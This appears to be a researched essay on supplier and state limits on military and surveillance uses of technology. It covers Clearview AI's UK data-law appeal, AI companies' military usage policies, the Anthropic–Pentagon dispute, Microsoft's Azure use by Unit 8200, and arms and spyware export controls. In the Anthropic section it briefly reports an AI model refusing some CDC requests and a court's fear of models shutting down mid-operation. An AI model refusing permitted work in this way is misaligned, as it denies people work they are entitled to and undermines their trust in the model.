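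The First-tier Tribunal, which hears such appeals first, agreed in October 2023. It accepted that British data law can reach a foreign company whose work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. But the law does not cover activities "outside the scope of Union law", a phrase Britain inherited from the EU. According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers acted in the later appeal, the tribunal decided that the law did not apply to Clearview because it did not apply to the policing and security work of Clearview's clients. Barristers writing in The Data Brief objected that Clearview "is not a foreign government".

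In October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. They held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states kept for themselves when they gave powers to the Union, and that a supplier does not acquire it by serving a foreign state. The lower tribunal had found that Clearview acted "exclusively in furtherance of" its clients' state functions, a finding the judges called "unexplained", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. In their summary, the judges described the clients as both public and private. They also interpreted monitoring broadly enough that automatically collecting and sorting faces for later use can count, even if nobody is watching.

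In *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR*, Privacy International welcomed the ruling. The charity, which had joined the case on the regulator's side, feared that states could otherwise "outsource intrusive processing activities" to companies beyond the law's reach.

Clearview got permission to appeal that December, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three questions, mostly as Privacy International described them, so Clearview's side comes second-hand:

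- Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour in the UK? It denies this. If the court finds that it does, the appeal fails.
- If it doesn't, does its work still "relate to" monitoring by its clients?
- If so, does it escape because those clients are foreign states?

Clearview has to win on the first question and then on one of the other two. Privacy International notes that the company does not claim a state's immunity for its own activities. Clearview's case on the third question rests on comity, the respect that states owe to each other's official acts. This argument has some merit, since a British order to delete photographs could remove a lead that police in Texas or Panama were relying on. But those police would still be free to investigate, and if Clearview won on this point, a private company could escape British data law by choosing customers such as foreign police.

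No judgment seems to have followed yet. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine was justified. More than four years after the regulator acted, it is therefore still unsettled whether the limit holds. If it does, it will bind only the supplier. The law firm RPC points out, in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, that foreign agencies' own use of the data for policing or national security would remain outside British law, so the limit would have little effect on a Ukrainian investigator looking for a drug dealer.

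The EU's AI Act is more favorable to suppliers on this point than the British judges were, because it would also exempt a company that worked only for armies and security services. Clearview sells to police as well, so the Act covers its product wherever the output reaches the EU. A rival could avoid that by giving up its police customers or by splitting into two companies, each with its own product.

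A ruling for Britain would also be hard to carry out. Clearview told the tribunal that only about 2% of its images carried data showing where they were taken. When it agreed in 2022 to stop making face templates from Illinois pictures, it identified them by that data and by clues such as the word "Chicago" in a web address. Most photographs of British residents have no such markers.

From evidence it heard in November 2022, the tribunal also found that Clearview kept every image a client uploaded for a search, along with the date and time, though its employees could not open the images. Ukraine had been using the service for eight months by then. If its accounts worked in the same way, the company was storing pictures of dead and captured soldiers uploaded by Ukrainian officials. The findings don't establish whether Clearview also trained its software on the uploaded images.

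## Can a company hold a government to the use it agreed to?

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for military purposes, and in the United States the executive branch can rewrite most of its own rules for such systems. The supplier's terms are therefore often the only limits on a military customer that its own government did not write.

### What a supplier can see

Most suppliers start with a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that every customer accepts. The supplier writes the list and can change it on its own. A contract clause is a promise by one customer, and neither side can change it without the other's agreement. Some suppliers also monitor how customers use the product, through staff or software. As a last resort, the supplier can suspend the customer's access.

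A policy or a contract clause restrains a customer that means to keep its word. If the customer doesn't, the supplier has to discover the breach, which is hard because armies and intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret. A supplier that sues also has to prove the breach. WhatsApp won its suit against NSO, but in 2026 it failed to convince the judge that NSO was violating the resulting injunction, partly because WhatsApp withheld details of how it detects spyware. A supplier can suspend a customer only if it can still cut off access to the product and is willing to lose the customer. Clearview could have cut off any Ukrainian agency, but is not known to have done so.

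How much a supplier can learn about the use of its software depends mostly on where the software runs. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, supplied a special version, Claude Gov, to the Pentagon and its contractors, who ran it on systems Anthropic did not control. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, records as undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Lin called Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon "purely contractual".

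Microsoft runs its Azure cloud in its own data centres and can switch a customer off, but it promises not to look at what customers store there. OpenAI kept more control when it agreed in February 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models stay in the cloud, it runs its own filters on them, and some of its staff have security clearances to work alongside the users.

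| Product | Where it runs | What the supplier sees | Can the supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Meta's downloadable models | Any computer the user chooses | Nothing | No |
| Claude Gov | Systems of the government and its contractors | Nothing directly | No, but it can refuse to supply the next model |
| Azure, as the Israeli army used it | Microsoft's data centres | How much storage and which services, but not the files | Yes |
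| OpenAI's models for the Pentagon | The cloud, behind OpenAI's filters | What its filters and cleared staff pick up | Yes |

### How the companies' rules widened

Google made the best-known promise in June 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

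Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the principles that replaced the list, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out any particular use. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

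Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company deleted the second phrase that month, and the news site The Intercept noticed two days later. OpenAI kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons, but said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an American arms maker, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its general policy of October 2025 allows national security and intelligence work that OpenAI has reviewed and approved.

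Meta lets people download Llama's weights under a licence whose use policy has barred military and espionage uses since Llama 2 came out in July 2023. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that American defence and security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin could use the models. Meta extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU's institutions. The policy for Llama 4, from April 2025, still bans military use for everyone else, so Meta has exempted more governments while hardly changing the wording of the ban.

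Those who were not on the list could use Llama anyway. A few days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised, but the researchers already had the weights. It is hard to see how a company could enforce a ban like Meta's once anyone can download the model.

Google and Meta justified their changes by rivalry with other powers and not by a particular war, so no ceasefire would reverse them.

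### The terms the Pentagon now gets

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to supply its model, Grok, without restrictions.

OpenAI's contract also lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", but the company says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's wording on weapons is weaker than the red line, because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Lawfare points out that Hegseth can rewrite the department's policy. OpenAI responds that the contract refers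 to laws and policies as they stand today. In the published wording, however, a date appears only next to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether later policy changes would apply.

The restriction to the cloud is probably a stronger limit. A drone that has to find its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre. But officers can still use a cloud model to help choose targets, and by September 2026 ChatGPT was working inside Maven.

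On surveillance, the original contract ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. Agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The new ban is an improvement, but it doesn't cover what an agency collects while looking for something else. All of OpenAI's limits are untested, and nobody has reported that the Pentagon tried to exceed one or that a filter stopped it.

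### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic eavesdropping unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, an article by the American Quaker organisation AFSC, says that there were millions of calls and that the unit had been storing them for three years.

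Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation of the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, and employees protested. In May Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. By September it had fired some protesters and police had arrested others, about a dozen people in all, according to The New Arab.

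After the Guardian's report, Microsoft began a second review, which its president, Brad Smith, described to employees in a published message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers read Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, but did not open the Israeli ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

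Those commitments are reasonable. A hospital would not put its patients' records on Azure if Microsoft's staff could read them whenever they suspected misuse. But the same promise prevented Microsoft from reading the files of a surveillance unit that was breaking the company's terms, so enforcement depended on people inside or near the unit talking to journalists.

On 25 September Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept the ministry as a customer and said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups wrote to ask the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military.

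The Guardian's follow-up, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in part, reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about six weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army commented. EFF, an American digital-rights group, had written to Amazon and Google about their services to Israel, and says that neither has given a substantive reply.

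The limit failed while Microsoft didn't know about the breach, and when Microsoft enforced it, Unit 8200 seems to have moved the work elsewhere. Microsoft did stop supplying the unit with those services, and other customers may have noticed. But nothing suggests that the unit stopped recording calls or lost the recordings it had.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its rules for them, and by January 2026 they could use the model for analysing foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The company kept two bans throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

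In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

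Pentagon officials replied that the military would obey the law and that a supplier should not add to it. Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, complained about Anthropic's proposal in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. That is a serious complaint, because no commander wants to phone a software company in an emergency. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with another vendor, how the military had used Claude in an operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

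| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors any business with the company; OpenAI reaches its own deal |
| Early March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon sets 180 days for removing its products |
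| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| Late March | Lin suspends the measures before the California court |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation before it |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

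The measures went much further than ending a contract. Hegseth's post of 27 February would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The formal designation was narrower and kept Anthropic's products out of national security systems. In the law that Lin considered, Congress aimed to protect those systems from sabotage by adversaries, and the Pentagon had never used this power against an American company in such a dispute. Yet in the same weeks officials acted as if they wanted Claude. At the February meeting Hegseth threatened, as an alternative, to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

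Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond. The Pentagon had at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Once it was clear that the company couldn't, the government's lawyers argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. They conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also said the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

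The appeals court in Washington was reviewing the designation under the second law, from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found no retaliation. It was troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This concern is different from sabotage and has some basis, since a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

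The two rulings concern different laws, but the judges also differed over how far to defer to the government in wartime. The United States began bombing Iran the day after Hegseth's post. When the appeals court refused a suspension in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin, however, said national security was no "blank check" for punishing critics.

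At the end of 2026 the case is still open. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, since it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts, and military contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work. They may use it for other work, and civilian agencies may buy it.

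### Did the use stop?

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's two bans removed and had the power to make refusal very expensive. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon did not get Claude on the terms it wanted, but the work continued with other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and all of Maven's "months ago". Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok, and Michael said they liked the new ChatGPT better than Claude. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to the BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

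The Pentagon's use moved elsewhere, but Anthropic had allowed most of the work that moved. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing, or that it has since used another model for either. OpenAI says the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. Hegseth wanted permission without exceptions, but that doesn't prove he wanted the uses Anthropic had banned. So it isn't known whether Anthropic's bans ever prevented any use, and Anthropic could not have found out.

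Google's departure from Maven had the same result in 2018, when Palantir took over the work. A single company's refusal can delay a government, and the Pentagon took about half a year to replace Claude during a war. The next refusal will probably delay it less, because Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model and needed several.

Refusing also became more expensive for companies, as Anthropic's competitors can see. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they came back into force. In its request for a rehearing, it argues that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

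### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, endangers soldiers even if it intends no sabotage. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche likewise said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

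People who agree with Anthropic's two limits should still take this argument seriously. A company with large sales in China could use the same freedom to bar the Pentagon from using its software to defend Taiwan. Voters did not elect its executives and could not remove them.

*What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the F-18 fighter with a list of things the buyer may not bomb. The United States sets similar limits when it sells F-18s abroad, since American law restricts what foreign buyers may do with American weapons. The comparison shows that conditions on use are an ordinary part of the arms trade, and that the Pentagon objects to being bound by them itself. A supporter of the administration can answer that in those sales a government, rather than a company,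 sets the limits.

The same article accepts that a private company may decide whether and to whom to sell. Under Lin's ruling, Anthropic can still refuse to sell without its two limits, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, goes further and argues that the government may not force Anthropic to create a model for uses it rejects. On this view, the state can punish a company for breaking a contract but not for declining one. Özden draws an analogy with the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in favour of a web designer who did not want to make websites for same-sex weddings.

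The danger to soldiers that the think tank describes is greatest when a supplier can interfere after the sale. Anthropic couldn't do so because it had handed the model over, but OpenAI can, because it runs the filters and may end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement on the day it broke with Anthropic. It may expect fewer quarrels with a supplier that has agreed to all lawful purposes. If so, the dispute was more about who has the final say over how the model is used than about a technical risk.

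"Lawful" is also a looser limit for the executive branch than for a private customer, because the executive writes some of the law. Hegseth can revise the weapons directive, just as Trump revoked the order behind Biden's framework for AI in national security. Companies can change their own terms too, and Google deleted its weapons pledge in a day. Congress could write either of Anthropic's limits into a statute. Elected representatives would then have made the decision, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

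## Do export licences and end-use promises hold?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying a similar model elsewhere. A government that licenses exports has more power over a foreign buyer. It can forbid all its companies to deliver, and it can withhold spare parts or the next shipment if the buyer misuses the last one.

### From licence to penalty

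An exporter applies for a licence by naming the item, the buyer and the intended use. Officials check the item against a list of controlled goods, ask what their intelligence services know about the buyer, and may refuse. Before approving a licence, they usually want an end-use undertaking, in which the buyer makes promises about how it will use the item. The buyer then has to keep those promises for as long as the item works, which can be decades for a missile.

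Some governments check whether buyers keep their end-use promises. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress on aid to Ukraine, describes two US programmes. Under Golden Sentry, the Pentagon monitors weapons that one government supplies to another. Under Blue Lantern, the State Department makes checks before and after it licenses commercial sales. Ordinary monitoring means regular visits to the buyer's bases, according to Federal Times (2024). For the most sensitive items, inspectors also count each item by serial number.

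An exporting state can rarely take an item back from a buyer that breaks its promise, but it can prosecute its own exporter, refuse new licences or suspend deliveries. In July 1982 the Reagan administration stopped sending cluster munitions to Israel after their use in Lebanon raised the question of whether Israel had broken the terms of supply. The suspension lasted until 1988. Suspending deliveries puts pressure only on a buyer that still needs something from the seller.

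Friendly governments tend to obey the rule on third-party transfer. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Germany had about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns and badly wanted to give them to Ukraine. Switzerland refused permission because of its neutrality, and Germany paid for a new production line instead of sending the rounds anyway. Israel likewise refused to let other countries pass its weapons to Ukraine, according to Oryx (2022), a blog that tracks military equipment. But Israel could not recall what it had already sold to Russia. Oryx also shows Israeli-made parts from a Forpost, a Russian-built drone of Israeli design that came down over Ukraine in March 2022.

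### Who got Pegasus

Israel's defence ministry told reporters that it approves cyber exports only to governments and "for lawful use", and that it also weighs "security and strategic considerations" (quoted in The New Arab's *Israel barred Pegasus spyware sale to Ukraine fearing Russian wrath*). These considerations prevailed in the two best-documented cases.

Ukraine had been asking for Pegasus since at least 2019, when it was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east, but Israel refused for fear of angering Russia, according to The Times of Israel's *Fearing Russian response, Israel reportedly refused Ukraine requests for NSO spyware*. The same fear affected a sale to Estonia. Russian troops were then in Syria, close to Israel's border, as The Hill's *Israel blocked Ukrainian effort to get spyware over fears of upsetting Russia* explains. Israel had a real interest in staying on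 good terms with them, but this had nothing to do with how Ukraine would use the spyware. By the strict test, the licence requirement held, because Ukraine asked for years and did not get the spyware.

When Saudi Arabia's licence for NSO's Pegasus spyware expired, Israel's defence ministry decided not to renew it because of abuse, citing the case of Jamal Khashoggi, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Crown Prince Phoned Netanyahu to Renew NSO License* (2022), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Without a licence, NSO could not maintain the software, and the Saudi systems began to crash. Calls to NSO, the Mossad and the ministry achieved nothing. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then telephoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, whose office told the ministry to solve the problem.

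Israel wanted Saudi Arabia to let Israeli planes cross its airspace on the way to the Gulf. This access was important to the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that normalised Israel's relations with several Arab states. The sources disagree on the order of events. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu* puts the call before the announcement of the accords, while Ynet's *NYT* dates the ministry's refusal to about a month after the signing. If Ynet is right, Israel was protecting a deal it already had. Netanyahu said it was a "complete lie" that Israel had offered such systems in a quid pro quo. He may have made no explicit bargain, but officials had refused the licence because of the buyer's conduct, and a politician overruled them with no reported change in that conduct.

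In November 2021 Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, according to Orbach (2021), *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*. Morocco and Mexico were also dropped. The cuts were probably in part a judgement on how governments had used the tools. Hungary, whose government was friendly to Israel but where journalists had been among the targets, is missing from the full list that The Hacker News (2021) published. But India is on it, although MediaNama points out that Pegasus was reportedly used there too, and so are Spain and Greece. The timing also suggests outside pressure, because Israel shortened the list three years after Khashoggi's death but at about the time the United States blacklisted NSO. Israel tightened its supervision further that December, after American diplomats' phones were hacked,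 and DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* called this the latest attempt to contain the fallout from the NSO scandals.

It isn't clear that anyone who already had Pegasus lost it when the list was shortened. The ministry said it takes "appropriate steps" when a buyer violates the terms, but would not confirm that it had cancelled any licence, according to The Siasat Daily. A country may also get access without appearing in the paperwork. A source told Forbidden Stories that Morocco had obtained Pegasus through the United Arab Emirates, years before either state had normal relations with Israel, and said that "an intermediary leaves no trace". The reporters could not verify the account.

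One victim has done more than the licensing state to hold a buyer accountable for misuse. In January 2026 a British court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay about £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a dissident in London. The judge found that the kingdom, or people it was responsible for, had infected al-Masarir's iPhones with Pegasus spyware, according to Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying*.

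### Counting American weapons in Ukraine

The American embassy in Kyiv closed when Russia invaded in February 2022, just as the largest weapons deliveries began. That October the DoD Inspector General reported that the Pentagon had too few people in the country to monitor the weapons as its policy required. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). They cover only items that need a serial-number check, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. A check is overdue if nobody has counted an item within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the last count.

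| Date | Value of items needing checks | Checks overdue | Value of overdue items |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | – | Monitoring to the required standard not possible | – |
| June 2023 | $1.69 billion | 60% | $1 billion |
| May 2024 | $2.61 billion | 12% | $200 million |

The Pentagon's records of closely monitored items in Israel became less complete during the war in Gaza. They covered 69% of those items before October 2023 and 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News (2025). So the improvement in Ukraine was not inevitable, and it took work by the US and Ukrainian governments.

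A weapon that is overdue for inspection isn't necessarily missing. Two-thirds of the overdue items in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and the inspectors thought Ukraine had probably fired many of them before anyone recorded their serial numbers. But much of the improvement came from Ukraine's own quarterly reports, which the Pentagon began to accept in place of American counts. Once Ukraine reports a missile as fired, lost or destroyed, the database stops listing it as overdue. Officials once found 421 items on hand that Ukraine had earlier reported as gone. These were probably honest mistakes, but a soldier who wanted to sell a missile could report it as fired, and no inspector would look for it.

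American weapons that reached Ukraine through third countries were harder to track. Other governments needed the State Department's written consent to pass them on. That rule worked, but no one was responsible for telling the Pentagon's inspectors about the transfers, and the database had no inventory data for 30% of the items that arrived this way.

As of June 2026 the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of the weapons sent to Ukraine, according to the Lead Inspector General. Four years without a confirmed case is some reassurance, especially as Russia would eagerly publicise one. There were attempts in 2022, when Ukraine's security services broke up several groups that had stolen Western arms, including members of a volunteer battalion, as CNN reported the following year from an inspector general's document. However, the report on the overdue checks did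 not look for diversion, according to Task & Purpose. The official definition of diversion also excludes weapons that Russia captures, so it would not cover the captured Javelins and Stingers that, according to a 2023 CNN report, Russia sent to Iran.

Ukraine's government has had little reason to sell weapons that it needs at the front, so its promise not to pass them on is largely untested. Its promises about where to fire them are a better test. Washington long refused to let Ukraine fire ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, deep into Russia. Ukraine had the missiles and Zelensky campaigned publicly against the ban, but Ukraine obeyed it until President Biden relaxed it in November 2024. Any violation would have been easy to see, and Ukraine needed further shipments.

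### The Stingers that did not come back

Governments lose that kind of influence when a war ends. From 1986 the CIA gave Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, to the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet army. Steve Coll's *Ghost Wars* (2004) puts the number at about 2,300. The Pakistani officers who handed them out reportedly demanded an empty launch tube before issuing another missile. That check made sense while the fighters expected more missiles.

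After the Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989, the CIA tried to buy back the remaining Stingers. It spent about $10 million and then, in 1993, asked Congress for $55 million more. Coll puts the going price at $80,000 to $150,000 a missile, at least twice what the American army paid for a new one. Owners had reason to hold out for a better offer, and the CIA was bidding against other buyers. In 1996 about 600 were still missing, more than a quarter of the original number, and American officials thought Iran had acquired as many as 100.

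No airliner is known to have been shot down with one of the missing missiles, and their batteries were ageing. The programme still failed to confine the weapon to its original war. Washington had given the missiles to armed groups through a foreign intelligence service, so it had no government to hold to a promise. Ukraine is a far better partner, with serial numbers, an army that reports its losses and a wish to join the EU. But it will still have many portable missiles when the fighting stops, and American officials will then have less to offer in return for a careful count.

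### Chinese parts in Russian drones

Both Russia and Ukraine build drones with Chinese parts, and Russia has increasingly used them to replace Western ones, according to Rushton (2026), in *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*. On 19 October 2026 Beijing published new licensing rules, which took effect on 18 November. The thresholds are in China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026):

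- Turbojet engines for drones, from 400 newtons of thrust, and other drone engines above 16 kilowatts. The first group includes the engines in Russia's jet-powered Geran attack drones.
- Radio equipment for the controlled drones that transmits at 30 dBm (one watt) or more, or lets one station control more than ten aircraft.
- Autopilots designed for drones, large electric motors with their speed controllers, and certain carbon-fibre propeller blades.
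- Drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for three hours or more. Those that manage between 30 minutes and three hours count if they can also cope with strong gusts, but the exporter only has to register the sale.
- Software designed for the controlled drones, and know-how for swarms, for navigation under jamming and for operating unmanned ground vehicles over weak radio links.

Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China but listed components that its export controls still leave out: the anti-jamming antennas in the Geran-2, navigation modules, cameras on stabilised mounts, and the small motors that move the Geran-4's control surfaces. China now requires a licence for anti-jamming navigation know-how but, by Vlasiuk's account, not for the finished antenna.

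The rules also leave out most of what goes into a small attack drone. The motor entry covers only motors of at least three kilowatts that turn at no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute, which suits large, slow propellers. Small attack drones use lighter motors that spin several times faster, and most of these drones can't stay up for 30 minutes. Software that recognises targets isn't listed either. A model that finds tanks in video from any camera is probably not "specially designed" for a controlled drone.

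Militarnyi's *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components* (2026) stresses that the restriction is a licence requirement and not a ban. A commerce ministry spokesperson said compliant applications will be approved, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Exporters must name the final user, and the authorities promise to pursue those responsible for illegal resale, but they can most easily reach people inside China. The announcement names neither Russia nor Ukraine. China has treated the United States more harshly, and since August drone exports there have needed a strict case-by-case review and cannot use the simplified procedure, according to MLex's *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US* (2026). So Chinese licensing, like Israel's, depends partly on relations with the buyer's government.

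The rules had been in force for less than three weeks by early December, so they are untested, but Russia's demand for jet engines should test them soon. Ukraine's prime minister said that Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, compared with 530 in August. If Russia launches drones at that rate for months, Beijing is granting licences, smugglers are evading the rules, or Russia has another source of engines.

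### The rules for surveillance software

The main international list of dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and most of Europe. China and Israel are not members, though Israel bases its own list on the Wassenaar one. Members agree by consensus on what to control and tell each other about some of the exports they refuse. Each government decides for itself whom to license, and the arrangement has no penalty for a bad decision.

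In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology: equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale, and systems that create, deliver and control "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs. They left out the intrusion software itself so that someone carrying an infected phone across a border would not need a licence. In 2017 they also exempted security researchers who share details of software flaws to get them fixed.

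The EU put this list into its dual-use regulation, and the 2021 version also covers unlisted products "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence for these if its government warns that the buyer may intend them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter's own checks suggest such a use, it must tell the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence. This is one of the few export rules that concern how a buyer treats its own citizens.

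The surveillance controls in the EU's dual-use regulation apply to covert surveillance, so a face-search tool that police use openly at a checkpoint may fall outside them. The regulation also asks officials to judge the risk before the sale but doesn't oblige them to inspect afterwards. National governments decide whether to grant licences, so the requirement does little if the government wants the sale. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to sell Predator spyware to Madagascar.

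### No serial number to check

Export law can cover software as well as weapons. The EU regulation counts emailing controlled software abroad, or letting someone abroad download it, as an export, and DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) notes that the Chinese rules also cover software and technologies. However, the EU does not control software that anyone can download, so many published AI models fall outside its export controls.

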